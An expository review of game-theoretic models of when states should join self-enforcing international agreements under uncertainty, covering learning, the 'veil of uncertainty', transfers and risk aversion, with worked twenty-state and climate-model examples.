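# The timing of joining international agreements under uncertainty about catastrophic risk

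## What does it mean for a state to wait, and how do treaty models represent it?

In international agreements on shared dangers, states agree to limit something they would otherwise keep doing, such as burning coal, in return for similar limits elsewhere. Negotiators often do not know how large the danger is. A government can then commit now or wait for clearer evidence, and economists and political scientists have disagreed since the late 1980s about which leads to better agreements. Nearly all of the formal work deals with pollution, especially climate change, but the same question arises for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time.

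Such agreements have to be self-enforcing. No higher authority can hold states to their promises, so an agreement's own terms must give them reasons to join and stay. *Uncertainty in Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (Kolstad 2003) gives an example of how uncertainty enters the decision. In March 2001 President George W. Bush cited "the incomplete state of scientific knowledge" when he opposed the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 treaty that limited the greenhouse gas emissions of industrial countries. Six months later the European Commission's delegation in Washington granted that uncertainties remained but called for urgent action, because delay could make climate change faster and larger. Kolstad does not claim to know how much the science actually influenced Bush.

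Even a single government in charge of the whole problem would find the timing hard. Acting early wastes money if the danger proves small. The government could instead wait and speed up if the danger proves large, provided the damage is still reversible. Kolstad and Ulph (2008), in *Learning and international environmental agreements*, point out that with a treaty, whether a state benefits from joining also depends on what the others do, and new information changes the calculation for all of them at once.

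### Cooper against Young

Richard Cooper, an economist at Harvard, studied the history of treaties against the spread of contagious disease in his chapter of *Can Nations Agree?* (Cooper, Eichengreen and colleagues, 1989). Fidler, in *The globalization of public health*, dates this field of diplomacy from 1851. Cooper concluded that so long as costs are positive and benefits uncertain, countries "are unlikely to cooperate systematically" (quoted in Kolstad). Governments that disagree about what a measure will achieve will not pay for it together until they have largely resolved that disagreement.

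By contrast, the political scientist Oran Young argued in *International Governance* (1994) that uncertainty helps, because negotiators find it easier to settle on rules before each knows exactly who will win and who will lose. In *Political leadership and regime formation* (1991), he had borrowed the phrase "veil of uncertainty" for this condition, in which the parties cannot easily predict how an arrangement will affect their interests over time.

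These claims conflict less than they seem to, because Cooper and Young had different unknowns in mind. Cooper's states did not know whether the measures would work at all, which is common uncertainty, or uncertainty about a quantity that will turn out the same for everybody. Young's states did not know which of them would bear the costs, which is distributional uncertainty. States that all expect to suffer equally from a danger of unknown size face much common uncertainty but no distributional uncertainty.

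Some early work on economic agreements supported Cooper where the uncertainty is shared by all countries. Kolstad cites Frankel and Rockett (1988), who used ten econometric models of the world economy to examine what happens when governments coordinate their policies based on the wrong one. They found that the countries could end up considerably worse off than with no agreement, which is a reason to wait until it is clearer which model is right.

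Kolstad also raises a caution that applies to all later models. Young's claim, and much of Cooper's, is about how difficult it is to agree, which game theory has no good way to measure. Game theory identifies equilibria, the outcomes that no player would depart from alone, but mostly does not address how hard it is for players to reach them. A model can therefore predict how many states would belong to a treaty once the facts are known, and how well off they would be, but not whether the talks would have been easier a decade earlier.

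### Signing, ratifying, complying

A state joins a treaty in steps and can wait at any of them. By signing, a government accepts the text and signals that it intends to ratify. Ratification binds the state, and many constitutions require the legislature to vote on it. Compliance follows, when the state carries out what the treaty requires.

In practice, one step does not always lead to the next. The United States refused to ratify a 1984 protocol that would have extended the life of the regime for northern fur seals. In *The politics of international regime formation*, Young reports the common explanation that the seal population fell sharply during the 1980s and many American animal-rights advocates thought the regime inadequate to deal with the decline. An agreement can also be in force and change very little. In *The Study of International Regimes*, Levy, Young and Zurn (1995) use the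 term "dead letter" for regimes with explicit written rules on which the parties' expectations do not converge, and give the many truce agreements in Bosnia as examples of written rules that meant little. In what they call a "classic" regime, clear violations are the exception, the injured parties protest by appealing to the rules, and the violators do not deny that the rules exist.

The treaty models compress all this into two stages. In the first, each state announces whether it is in or out. This is closest to ratification, since no state can take back its announcement before it acts. In the second, the members jointly decide how far to restrain themselves, and then do so. Members always comply, so a state can escape the joint decision only by staying out. In these models, a state waits if it makes its announcement after the size of the harm becomes known. A government that signs early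 but ratifies ten years later, after seeing the evidence, has waited in this sense. The models do not represent a government that ratifies early and then delays carrying out its commitments.

### The membership game

Scott Barrett (1994) and Carlo Carraro and Domenico Siniscalco (1993) laid the foundations of this two-stage approach. Its simplest version has N identical states. Each state i chooses a level of the harmful activity, xᵢ, anywhere from 0 (full restraint) to 1 (no restraint), and X is the total over all states. The payoff to state i is

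πᵢ = π₀ + xᵢ − γX

Here π₀ is a fixed sum, large enough to keep payoffs positive. The second term is the benefit a state gets from its own activity, scaled so that a full unit is worth 1. The third term is the harm, and the unit damage cost γ is the harm that one unit of activity in any state does to each state, relative to the benefit the acting state gets from it. Because the payoff is linear in xᵢ, an intermediate level of activity is never better than both extremes, so Kolstad and Ulph let each state choose only 0 or 1.

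A treaty can help in this model only when γ is between 1/N and 1. Each state then gains by continuing its activity, whatever the others do, but all are worse off if all continue than if all stop. If γ is 1 or more, a state's activity harms that state at least as much as it benefits it, so the state has no reason to continue even without a treaty. If γ is 1/N or less, the total harm to all N states is no greater than the benefit to the one that acts, so even a world government would have no reason to intervene.

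We can find out who joins by working back from the second stage. An outsider never restrains itself, because each unit of activity brings it a benefit of 1 and a harm of γ, which is less than 1. Members also take one another's losses into account. In an agreement with n members, a unit of activity by one member brings a benefit of 1 but harms the group by nγ, so members restrain themselves only when nγ is at least 1. An agreement with fewer than 1/γ members therefore doesn't change its members' behavior.

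In the first stage, a coalition is stable if no member would gain by leaving and no outsider would gain by joining. In this model, the stable coalition has 1/γ members, rounded up to a whole number.

With twenty states and γ = 0.0952, 1/γ is about 10.5, so the formula gives 11 members. If one of the eleven left, the other ten would stop restraining themselves, because 10 × 0.0952 = 0.952, which is less than 1. The leaver would gain 1 from its own activity but suffer 11 × 0.0952 = 1.047 in additional harm from its own activity and that of the other ten, so it stays, by a margin of 0.047. If one of twelve members left, the remaining eleven would still have reason to restrain themselves. The leaver would gain 1 and lose only the 0.0952 from its own activity, so it would leave. For the same reason, none of the nine states outside an eleven-member treaty wants to join.

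Each of the eleven members is pivotal, because if it left, the other ten would give up. This threat is believable because giving up would be the best choice for the remaining ten, not a way to punish the leaver. Members therefore stay even though outsiders do much better. Measured from π₀, a member ends up at −0.857 and an outsider at +0.143, while with no agreement every state would be at −0.904, slightly worse than a member.

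The precise number should not be taken too seriously. Kolstad notes that it depends on counting states in whole units; with a continuous number of members, stability in this sense would be hard to find at all. Other assumptions give very different coalitions. Carraro and Siniscalco found that no more than three states join when states can choose any level of emissions and members and outsiders move at the same time. Chander and Tulkens assumed that the whole agreement lapses if any state leaves, and found that a suitable division of the gains could then keep every state in. Kolstad doubts that this threat is credible, since the remaining members might be expected to do the best they can without the defector. Barrett later showed that differences between states can also support larger coalitions.

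One consequence of the formula is discouraging, in Kolstad and Ulph's word. As γ rises, 1/γ falls, so worse harms produce smaller coalitions. If the harm is severe, a handful of states already has reason to restrain itself, and any state beyond that handful can leave without bringing the agreement down. The effect is large, as the formulas show for twenty states (gains are relative to having no agreement, in units of one state's benefit from unrestrained activity):

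| Unit damage cost γ | Members | Gain if all 20 restrained themselves | Gain from the stable coalition | Share achieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06 | 17 | 4.0 | 3.4 | 85% |
| 0.0952 | 11 | 18.1 | 9.9 | 55% |
| 0.26 | 4 | 84.0 | 16.8 | 20% |
| 0.55 | 2 | 200.0 | 20.0 | 10% |

The treaty achieves more in absolute terms as the harm gets worse, but from the first row to the last, the actual gain grows about six-fold while the possible gain grows fifty-fold.

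### Three moments at which the truth can arrive

So far the states have known γ. Now suppose that γ will turn out to be either low or high, that it will be the same for every state, and that every state knows the odds. Kolstad and Ulph distinguish three cases according to when the states learn the true value.

Under No Learning, states learn the true value of γ only after they have decided whether to join and members have chosen how far to restrain themselves, so they make both decisions knowing only the odds. Under Partial Learning, they learn it between the two decisions. States must decide whether to join before they know the harm, but members can then hold back if it is high, or carry on if it is low and they are too few to benefit from restraint. Under Full Learning, which Kolstad and Ulph call Complete Learning, states know γ before they decide whether to join. If the two possible values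 were 0.06 and 0.13, twenty states would form a coalition of 17 at the lower value and 8 at the higher.

The models represent waiting as Full Learning, which is a very stylised form of it. All states learn the whole truth at the same time, without paying for it. The basic model also has a single period, so no harm builds up in the meantime and states lose nothing by waiting. The states don't choose to wait, since the modeller fixes when they learn the truth and compares the outcomes. Pollution does accumulate in a two-period model by Ulph (2004), where states either commit once for both periods (fixed membership) or decide again after learning the truth (variable membership). Kolstad and Ulph treat these as the counterparts of Partial and Full Learning, respectively.

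A single decision-maker is never worse off getting the answer earlier, because it can always ignore it. Several states can be worse off, because the answer changes which of them join. Which of the three cases leaves them best off depends partly on their attitude to risk.

Risk aversion is the degree to which a state prefers a certain outcome to a gamble with the same average. Suppose a state can have either a certain payoff of 100 or a coin toss between 50 and 150. A risk-neutral state is indifferent, because both options average 100. A risk-averse state takes the certain 100, and would accept somewhat less to avoid the toss, because losing 50 would hurt it more than winning 50 would help. Economists commonly express the strength of this preference as a number, ρ, and value a payoff π at π^(1−ρ)/(1−ρ). A state with ρ = 0 is risk neutral and values the toss at 100. With ρ = 2 it would exchange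 the toss for a certain 75, and with ρ = 10 for about 54, which is close to the worst outcome of 50. A household in that position would buy insurance, but states that face a common harm have little chance to insure one another, because the bad outcome would hit all of them at once.

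## If states are risk neutral, is it better to sign before or after the facts are known?

Kolstad and Ulph studied states with ρ = 0, which care only about the average outcome, facing a harm that will turn out the same for all of them. Such states usually do better to sign before they know the facts, provided that they also fix their actions then. If they learn the facts before signing, more of them join on average, but the treaty does less good. If they sign first and choose their actions after learning the facts, they usually do worst.

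The membership result comes from a 2003 paper by Kolstad, published in 2007 as *Systematic uncertainty in self-enforcing international environmental agreements*. Alistair Ulph derived the welfare loss using a two-period model in *International environmental agreements with a stock pollutant, uncertainty and learning*. In their joint 2008 paper, Kolstad and Ulph combined these results in a single-period model and added the welfare effects of Partial Learning.

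### What knowledge is worth to a single government

Suppose one world government controls all twenty states, and the unit damage cost γ is either 0.03 or 0.13 with equal probability. At 0.03, a unit of activity brings a benefit of 1 and does 20 × 0.03 = 0.6 of harm across the world, so the government should allow it. At 0.13, the harm is 2.6, and the government should stop it. If the government doesn't know which value is true, it has to use the average, 0.08, at which the harm is 1.6. It therefore stops all activity, and the world's total payoff is 0, leaving out the fixed sums π₀ here and in all the totals below. If it learns the truth first, it gets 8 in the low case (twenty units, each with a net benefit of 0.4) and 0 in the high case, for an average of 4.

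Like any lone decision-maker, the government could also have ignored the information and taken 0. Kolstad and Ulph find that the literature on single governments is ambiguous about whether a government that expects to learn more should restrain itself more or less in the meantime. But in all the standard models in that literature, information never has negative value.

This guarantee no longer holds once several parties respond to the same news and to one another. Economists knew of similar cases long before anyone applied the idea to treaties. Dietrich Braess showed in 1968 that a new road can slow every driver in a network, and Jack Hirshleifer showed in 1971 that information released before people trade can prevent them from insuring one another.

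Kolstad and Ulph design their treaty model so that even a world government would gain nothing from learning the true value of γ. Both possible values lie in the range where a treaty can help, so in either case a world government would stop all activity, and states without a treaty would all carry on. Learning changes neither outcome, so it can matter only by changing who joins the treaty.

### Why welfare falls faster than the harm rises

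When n members restrain themselves, only the N − n outsiders are still active. Each of them adds a benefit of 1 and a total harm of Nγ, so the world's total payoff is

W = (N − n)(1 − Nγ)

This is negative because Nγ is greater than 1. If the number of members stayed the same whatever the harm, W would fall linearly as γ rises. The average of its values at a low and a high γ would then equal its value at the average γ, so learning the truth in advance would have no value.

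But the stable coalition has about 1/γ members, so it shrinks as γ rises. A higher γ therefore means more outsiders, each of whom does more harm, and W falls faster and faster. Because the curve of W bends downward, the average of W at the two possible values of γ is lower than W at the average γ. The states are therefore better off acting on the average γ than learning which of the two values is true.

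The algebra shows how large the loss is. Ignoring the rounding to whole states and putting 1/γ in place of n gives

W = 2N − N²γ − 1/γ

The first two terms have the same average whether or not states know γ. The last term, 1/γ, is the number of members. So, apart from rounding, learning γ lowers the expected total by as much as it raises expected membership.

This happens because outsiders gain much more from a treaty than members of a stable coalition do. In the eleven-member treaty described earlier, a member is better off by 0.047 than with no agreement, while an outsider is better off by 1.047. The total gain is therefore roughly one unit for each outsider, and anything that raises the average size of the stable coalition lowers the average number of outsiders. At any given γ, one more state that restrains itself still adds Nγ − 1 to the total, but large coalitions are stable only where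 Nγ − 1 is small.

### An example with twenty states

*Uncertainty, Learning and International Environmental Agreements* (Ulph, Pintassilgo and Finus, 2018) gives an example with twenty states in which γ is equally likely to be 0.0615 or 0.1289, an average of 0.0952.

Under No Learning, risk-neutral states behave as if γ were certain to be 0.0952, because their payoffs are linear in γ. Eleven of them join and restrain themselves, and nine stay out. The total payoff is 9 × (1 − 1.23) = −2.07 if γ turns out to be low and 9 × (1 − 2.578) = −14.20 if it turns out to be high. The average is −8.14.

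Under Full Learning, seventeen states join if γ is low, and the total is 3 × (1 − 1.23) = −0.69. Only eight join if γ is high, and the total is 12 × (1 − 2.578) = −18.94. The average of the two totals is −9.81.

Under Partial Learning, only eight states join, for reasons explained below. They restrain themselves if γ is high, but no state does if it is low. The total is −18.94 if γ is high and −4.60 if it is low, which averages −11.77.

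| | Members if harm is low | Members if harm is high | Expected membership | Total if low | Total if high | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No Learning | 11 | 11 | 11 | −2.1 | −14.2 | −8.1 |
| Full Learning | 17 | 8 | 12.5 | −0.7 | −18.9 | −9.8 |
| Partial Learning | 8 | 8 | 8 | −4.6 | −18.9 | −11.8 |
| No agreement | 0 | 0 | 0 | −4.6 | −31.6 | −18.1 |

States that wait for the facts form their larger treaty when the harm is low, which is when each member adds less to the world's welfare. Compared with No Learning, Full Learning adds six members when the harm is low and removes three when it is high. The six extra members are worth 0.23 each to the world, or 1.38 together, while the three missing members would have been worth 1.578 each, or 4.73 together.

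A treaty that states join after learning the truth is still much better than no treaty. With full restraint the total would be 0, a gain of 18.1 over no agreement. No Learning achieves 55% of that gain, Full Learning 46% and Partial Learning 35%.

The example also shows why treaties shouldn't be judged by counting signatures. Treaties made after the science was settled had more members on average than those made before, 12.5 compared with 11, but did less good. Kolstad put the result in terms of membership, concluding that uncertainty tends to shrink the coalition, which seems to fit Cooper's view. But in the same model, welfare is higher with the smaller coalition that forms before the facts are known.

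### Signing early but deciding later what to do

Under Partial Learning, governments join before the facts are known and decide how far to restrain themselves once the evidence is in. In the model, this usually gives the worst result of the three cases.

Once a coalition learns γ, it never restrains itself if it has fewer than eight members. With eight to sixteen, it restrains itself only if γ is high. With seventeen or more, it always restrains itself.

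In an eleven-member coalition, the size that was stable under No Learning, a member does better by leaving. If γ is high, the other ten will still restrain themselves, because 10 × 0.1289 = 1.289 is more than 1, so the leaver gains 1 from its own activity and suffers only 0.1289 in extra harm. If γ is low, leaving changes nothing, because nobody was going to restrain themselves anyway. The same calculation applies to every size from sixteen down to nine.

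States stop leaving when eight members remain. If one of the eight left, the other seven would give up even if γ is high, because 7 × 0.1289 = 0.902, which is less than 1. The state that left would gain 1 but lose 8 × 0.1289 = 1.031, so none of the eight leaves.

Under No Learning, the eleven members stayed in the treaty because each was pivotal. If members can act on the evidence, ten of them will carry on in the serious case even without the eleventh. This sensible response to serious danger makes the treaty easier to exploit, because it removes the threat that kept the eleventh in.

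For the same reason, the good result under No Learning depends on the strong assumption that states finish acting before they learn γ, and so cannot change their minds. If they could, the eleven members would jointly prefer to stop restraining themselves if they learned that γ was low, since 11 × 0.0615 is only 0.68. If they learned that γ was high, each would prefer to leave and let the other ten continue. Real treaties last for decades while the science improves, so signing one early resembles No Learning only if the signatories cannot later revise their commitments or leave. Otherwise it is closer to Partial Learning, and the case for signing early is much weaker.

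### When one outcome is much likelier than the other

Partial Learning does not always fail. A coalition of seventeen can also be stable if low damage is likely enough. Suppose one of the seventeen is thinking of leaving:

- If γ is low, the other sixteen would give up, since 16 × 0.0615 = 0.984. The leaver would gain 1 and lose 17 × 0.0615 = 1.0455, which leaves it worse off by 0.0455.
- If γ is high, the other sixteen would carry on. The leaver would gain 1 and lose 0.1289, which leaves it better off by 0.8711.

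The possible gain is about nineteen times the possible loss, so the member stays only if low damage is about nineteen times as likely as high damage. In general, the probability of low damage has to be at least

(1 − γₕ)/(nₗγₗ − γₕ)

where γₗ and γₕ are the low and high values and nₗ is the size of the coalition at the low value. In the example this comes to about 0.95.

Above that threshold, signing early and acting later can be the best of the three arrangements. If the probability of low damage is 96%, the expected total is −0.85 with the seventeen-member coalition, compared with −1.14 under No Learning and −1.42 under Full Learning. But the eight-member coalition is also stable, and if it forms, the expected total is −5.17. Ulph and colleagues assume that states will settle on the larger coalition because every state is better off with it. Kolstad is more cautious and stresses that the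 smaller coalition is an equilibrium whenever high damage is possible.

He also explains that staying outside the larger coalition becomes more tempting as high damage becomes more probable. When damage is high, the others restrain themselves anyway, so an outsider saves the cost of restraint and still enjoys most of the benefit. The larger coalition always fails if the probability of high damage is greater than the average value of γ, as it is when the probability is 0.5 and the average is 0.0952.

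The temptation to leave a coalition is weaker when a state outside it suffers badly from its own activity. If γ were either 0.3 or 0.9, a state that left a restraining coalition in the high case would gain 1 and lose 0.9. A coalition of four would then be stable if the probability of low damage were at least one third. Kolstad concludes that, in general, learning between signing and acting tends to enlarge treaties that would otherwise be small and shrink those that would otherwise be large.

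The comparison between Full Learning and No Learning also depends on the odds of high damage. Ulph and colleagues report that Karp (2012), in *The effect of learning on membership and welfare*, found that when states are risk neutral, expected membership is higher under Full Learning if high damage is almost certain, and higher under No Learning if low damage is almost certain.

The twenty-state example follows the same pattern. Suppose high damage has a probability of 97%. Under No Learning, eight states join, as they would if high damage were certain. Under Full Learning, eight usually join, but there is a 3% chance that seventeen do, so expected membership is 8.27. The expected total also improves slightly, from −18.45 to −18.39. If high damage has a probability of only 1%, seventeen states join under No Learning. Under Full Learning, there is a 1% chance that only eight join, which lowers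 expected membership to 16.91 and the expected total from −0.73 to −0.87.

These exceptions may not deserve much weight, because in this model they come from rounding membership to a whole number of states. Without rounding, expected membership would be higher under Full Learning whatever the probability of high damage. With rounding, the ranking can flip more than once. In the example, No Learning also has the higher membership when the probability of high damage is between about 89% and 94%. The threshold for the seventeen-member coalition is just as sensitive to small changes. If γₗ were 0.059 instead of 0.0615, the coalition would still have seventeen members, but low damage would need a probability of more than 99% for it to hold. Kolstad calls this sensitivity "somewhat synthetic" and does not expect to see it in the real world.

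The ranking of No Learning above Full Learning is more robust. When Ulph and colleagues drew the numbers at random, No Learning gave risk-neutral states the highest expected total in about 87% of cases.

### What depends on the all-or-nothing choice

States in this model choose either full restraint or none because their payoffs are linear. The results would change if payoffs were nonlinear, for example if each additional unit of restraint reduced a state's payoff by more than the last. States would then vary their level of restraint with the size of the harm.

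In that case, learning would help a world government, which could match its restraint to the true γ. It could also matter to states acting without a treaty. Kolstad and Ulph point to earlier two-country models, by Ulph and Ulph (1996) and Ulph and Maddison (1997), in which information changes the outcome whether or not the countries cooperate. They find no change in either case because their own model allows states only a simple choice.

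The downward bend in total welfare, which makes information harmful, depends on the same simplification. In Kolstad and Ulph's model, treaty members already restrain themselves fully and outsiders not at all, so a worse harm can only change how many states are in each group. As they acknowledge, one might expect states to cut back further as γ rises, which would reduce the damage and could bend the curve the other way. If real members can do more when they learn that the danger is large, their extra effort has to be weighed against the loss of members, and the model cannot show which is greater.

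Coalition size can swing from seventeen members to eight because a coalition collapses completely when it falls one member short. If states could adjust gradually, the remaining members would respond to a departure by doing somewhat less, and a single state would rarely be decisive. This is one reason Carraro and Siniscalco found a limit of three members. But much larger coalitions are possible if the treaty's members move first and outsiders react to them.

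Information can hurt a group by changing who cooperates, even if states do not face an all-or-nothing choice. Whether it does so in a particular case is an empirical question, and there has been little testing. Kolstad and Ulph cite a first attempt by Dellink, Finus and Olieman (2006) to apply the analysis to an empirical model of climate change. It gave "some limited support" to the claim that states lose by learning everything before they join.

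## Is agreement easier while no state knows whether it will win or lose?

Young's case for signing early concerns distributional uncertainty, where news can reveal which states will win and which will lose. The twenty-state example had no such uncertainty because every state suffered the same harm.

Young took the phrase "veil of uncertainty" from Brennan and Buchanan, who used it in *The Reason of Rules* (1985) to explain how a society can agree on a constitution. People who choose a long-lasting rule cannot tell what position they will be in when it applies. Brennan and Buchanan therefore expected them to choose fair rules, whose outcomes would be "broadly acceptable, regardless of where the participant might be located in such outcomes" (quoted in Kolstad). Kolstad finds the argument persuasive, but points out that neither they nor Young formalized it.

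In a 1998 paper on acid rain, Carsten Helm modelled how agreement can be easier while states don't know whether they will win or lose. In his model, two states look identical before the facts are known, and both cooperate. Once each knows its own situation, they differ so much that cooperation is no longer an equilibrium. Kolstad doubts that we can learn much from a two-state model about treaties among many states.

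### Three states behind the veil

Na and Shin (1998), in *International Environmental Agreements under Uncertainty*, used three states, which is enough for some to join while another stays out. All three have the same costs of restraint, but they benefit from it to different degrees. In a simple form, the payoff to state i is

πᵢ = bᵢA − aᵢ²/2

Here aᵢ is state i's own restraint, A is the total over all states, and bᵢ is what state i gains from each unit of restraint by any state. Each additional unit costs a state more than the last, so states choose a level of restraint rather than all or nothing. A state acting alone chooses aᵢ = bᵢ. Members of an agreement also count one another's gains, so each sets its aᵢ to the sum of all members' b values.

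Suppose the three values of b are 1, 2 and 3, and nobody knows which state will get which. Each state then expects a b of 2. If all three join, each restrains itself by 6 units and expects a net benefit of 2 × 18 − 18 = 18. If one leaves, the other two restrain themselves by 4 units each and the leaver by 2, so the leaver expects 2 × 10 − 2 = 18, the same as it would as a member. If indifferent states join, as this literature usually assumes, the agreement of all three is stable.

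Now suppose the states learn their values before they decide. The state with b = 1 would get 18 − 18 = 0 as a member. It stays out because the other two would still do 5 units each, which would give it 11 − 0.5 = 10.5. The other two don't form an agreement either, because the state with b = 2 would get 9.5 as a member and 10 if every state acted alone. The total payoff is 29, compared with 54 when all three signed before learning their values.

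If the values are closer together, say 4, 5 and 6, the two states that benefit most keep an agreement and the third stays out. Na and Shin found that at most two states ever join after learning. They concluded that coalitions are more likely the sooner negotiations take place, and that better scientific information may do harm.

But the full agreement among three states only just holds while none of them knows whether it will win or lose, because each is exactly indifferent between staying and leaving. Any difference between them, however small, would make the one that benefits least leave. Adding a fourth state would also break the full agreement, even if no state had learned anything.

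### Paying the losers to stay

In Na and Shin's model, states cannot pay one another. Fujita (2005), in *The Effects of Learning on the Existence of Stable International Environmental Agreements*, extended the model to any number of states and allowed such payments, usually called transfers.

Transfers can keep all three states in the agreement in the three-state example. If all three join after learning that their values of b are 1, 2 and 3, their payoffs before transfers are 0, 18 and 36. By leaving, they could get 10.5, 18 and 22.5, which add up to 51. The full agreement is worth 54, enough to give each state what it would get by leaving, with 3 left over. The state with b = 3 could pay 11 to the first state and 1 to the second, and all three would be better off staying. If the states were identical, nothing would be left over.

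With more states, the answer depends on what happens after one leaves. If the whole agreement lapses, Fujita finds that any number of states can all join, before or after learning, though Kolstad questioned whether this threat is credible. If the remaining states continue to cooperate, four or more states can never all stay in an agreement negotiated before learning, but they sometimes can in one negotiated after learning. Suppose four states receive 10, 20, 30 and 40 percent of the total benefit. The amounts that each could get by leaving alone add up to about 12 percent more than the full agreement is worth, so no transfers can keep all four in. If the shares are 10, 10, 20 and 60 percent, those amounts add up to slightly less than the agreement is worth, and suitable transfers can keep all four in.

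Fujita concluded that timing has no significant effect on whether all states join, and called Na and Shin's result questionable. That conclusion seems to understate the effect of timing, since with four or more states and no threat of collapse, a full agreement is possible only after learning. But Fujita looked only at agreements that include every state, and most treaties in these models are much smaller.

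### What the states are uncertain about

In *International Environmental Agreements under Uncertainty* (working paper 2010, published 2012), Finus and Pintassilgo also compared smaller agreements. They assigned the benefit values 1 to n to n states in random order, so that the states know the total but not who gets what. Without transfers, Na and Shin's result still holds. Three states join if they decide before learning their benefits, but if they decide afterwards and there are at least four states, only the two with the highest benefits join.

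When states know their values, the loss comes from a less efficient division of cuts as well as from fewer members. In the three-state example with no treaty, states that don't know their values each cut 2 units, at a total cost of 6. If they do know, they cut 1, 2 and 3 units. The total cut is the same, but it costs 7 because the third state makes expensive cuts while the first leaves cheaper ones undone. Finus and Pintassilgo find a loss of this kind in every coalition that leaves some states out.

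They then changed what the states don't know. For ten or more states, the results are:

| What is unknown | Transfers | Members if states join before learning | Members if they join after | Expected total, best first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who benefits | No | 3 | 2 | No Learning, Partial, Full |
| Who benefits | Yes | 3 | More than 3 on average | Full Learning, No Learning, Partial |
| Who has high costs | No | 3 | 2 | Partial Learning, Full, No Learning |
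| Who has high costs | Yes | 3 | 3 | Full and Partial equal, then No Learning |
| How large the benefit is | Makes no difference | 3 | 3 | Full and Partial equal, then No Learning |

Ignorance gives the best result only in the first row. Transfers reverse the result there because a treaty among different states can move restraint to wherever it costs least, and the members keep that saving to themselves. The more the members differ, the more they save and the more they can pay reluctant states. The members must differ a good deal for this reversal to happen, however. With four to nine states, No Learning still gives the best total even with transfers.

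When states don't know which of them have high costs, learning this before they act helps even without transfers, because members can then give more of the work to those with low costs.

The last row covers common uncertainty, for which No Learning usually ranked first in the all-or-nothing model. Here three states join whatever the size of the benefit, so the treaty loses no members when states learn, and all states can match their restraint to what they have learned. The all-or-nothing model left the trade-off between these two effects open, but here learning is better, at least for treaties that would have stayed small anyway. Finus and Pintassilgo (2013), in *The role of uncertainty and learning for the success of international climate agreements*, concluded that the conditions under which the veil helps are the exception.

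### Separate draws in the all-or-nothing model

In his 2003 paper, Kolstad also considered distributional uncertainty, where some states turn out to have a high damage cost and others a low one. States joined before they knew their own cost and acted after they learned it. He concluded that the coalitions would be exactly the same as under common uncertainty, because states have the same expectations in both cases when they decide whether to join.

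This argument seems hasty. Under common uncertainty, a coalition's members all turn out to have high values or all turn out to have low ones. If each state's value is drawn separately, a coalition can include both kinds of member, and it then acts on their average value. With the two values from the twenty-state example, an eleven-member coalition would do nothing if all its members had the low value, but would restrain itself if five had the high value and the other six the low one.

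In *Uncertainty, Learning and Heterogeneity in International Environmental Agreements*, Kolstad and Ulph (2011) returned to the case in which each state draws its own damage cost. In *Uncertainty and Climate Treaties*, Dellink and Finus (2009) report that this line of work mostly gives the same ranking as the twenty-state example, and that its models leave out transfers.

### Twelve regions and a changing climate

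Dellink and Finus tested whether the pessimistic conclusion about learning holds in a model with realistic differences between states. Their working paper, whose final version appeared in 2012, uses a climate model called STACO, which divides the world into twelve regions, including the United States, Japan, the fifteen older members of the European Union, China and India. Each region decides once whether to join an agreement that lasts from 2011 to 2110.

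In Dellink and Finus's model, regions are unsure about the worldwide damage from emissions, their own share of it, and the cost of cutting emissions. Cutting a tonne of carbon avoids an average of 77 dollars of damage. Dellink and Finus drew 20,000 sets of values for the unknowns and worked out which coalitions would be stable, with and without transfers. They repeated this under five sets of assumptions, varying the discount rate, the regions' expected shares of the damage, and the uncertainty about those shares.

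The table shows the expected gain to the world from cutting emissions in the base scenario, in trillions of US dollars. Where several treaties are stable, the figure is the average across them.

| | No treaty | Treaty without transfers | Treaty with transfers | All twelve regions cooperate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No Learning | 10.4 | 10.9 | 15.4 | 29.5 |
| Partial Learning | 14.7 | 15.5 | 24.3 | 43.3 |
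| Full Learning | 14.7 | 15.1 | 30.8 | 43.3 |

No Learning comes last in every column, in this scenario and the other four. Without transfers, it does worse mostly because regions that know the facts choose better levels of restraint, even when each acts alone without a treaty. This effect by itself raises the total from 10.4 to 14.7.

Comparing Partial with Full Learning isolates the effect of the veil better, because the two differ only in what the regions know when they join. Without transfers, joining behind the veil is slightly better (15.5 against 15.1), as Young would expect. With transfers, joining after learning is much better (30.8 against 24.3). Dellink and Finus find both rankings in all five scenarios.

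Transfers matter more than timing. Without them, only one treaty in each scenario is stable while no state knows whether it will win or lose. In four of the five scenarios its only members are Japan and the European Union, and in the fifth it has three members. Averaged over the five scenarios, treaties without transfers achieve 1 to 4 percent of the gain from full cooperation. With transfers, they achieve 26 percent under No Learning, 39 percent under Partial Learning and 63 percent under Full Learning. In the base scenario, the treaty most often stable under Full Learning has nine members, including China, India and the European Union but not the United States or Japan.

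When Dellink and Finus doubled the spread of the uncertainty about regional shares, the Full Learning total rose from 30.8 to 38.2 with transfers and fell from 15.1 to 13.2 without them. So the prospect of large differences between winners and losers can be a reason to wait if the winners can compensate the losers, and a reason to hurry if they can't.

These figures are only as reliable as their inputs, some of which Dellink and Finus call "guesstimates". Higher welfare also doesn't always mean less pollution. Without transfers, regions emit more on average when they know the true costs and benefits, because uninformed regions tend to cut emissions more than they would with that knowledge.

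### When to keep the veil

According to Finus and Pintassilgo, the veil of uncertainty may help when states are less sure about who will gain from cooperation than about how much there is to gain, especially if they will turn out to differ more than they expected. Real states often know too much about their likely shares for the veil to help. In the STACO model's base scenario, before any learning, Eastern Europe expects about 1 percent of the benefits of cutting emissions and the European Union about 24 percent. These known differences help to explain why so few regions join even behind the veil.

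When states cannot tell who will lose, signing early makes sense mainly if the winners could not compensate the losers later. The climate model assumes ideal lump-sum transfers, while actual climate policy has moved money indirectly, by allocating emission permits. The necessary payments may also be politically impossible. In Kolstad's example, a climate agreement mostly benefits poor countries while rich ones bear the costs. For everyone to gain, the poor countries would have to pay the rich, which he calls "a political non-starter".

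As under common uncertainty, signing early works only if states cannot leave once they learn the facts. In the three-state example, the state that turns out to have b = 1 would do better outside the agreement, so the others would have to pay it to stay.

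## Does risk aversion make it better to wait?

Ulph and colleagues added risk aversion to the all-or-nothing treaty model, in which every state faces the same unknown harm. Risk-neutral states usually do best to sign and act before they know how large the harm is. With even moderate risk aversion, states in most cases do better if they know this before they join.

In the model, risk aversion makes treaty members more willing to restrain themselves, so a smaller group will do it, and states beyond that group can leave without causing the treaty to collapse. A treaty signed before the facts are known therefore has fewer members. This differs from ordinary caution, which means waiting to act until the prospects are clearer.

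Economists often treat governments as risk neutral, because a large country can pool many independent risks across its population. Boucher and Bramoullé (2010), in *Providing Global Public Goods under Uncertainty*, argue that this assumption doesn't suit climate change. Climate risks hit whole communities at once, and the potential damage is large relative to the economy.

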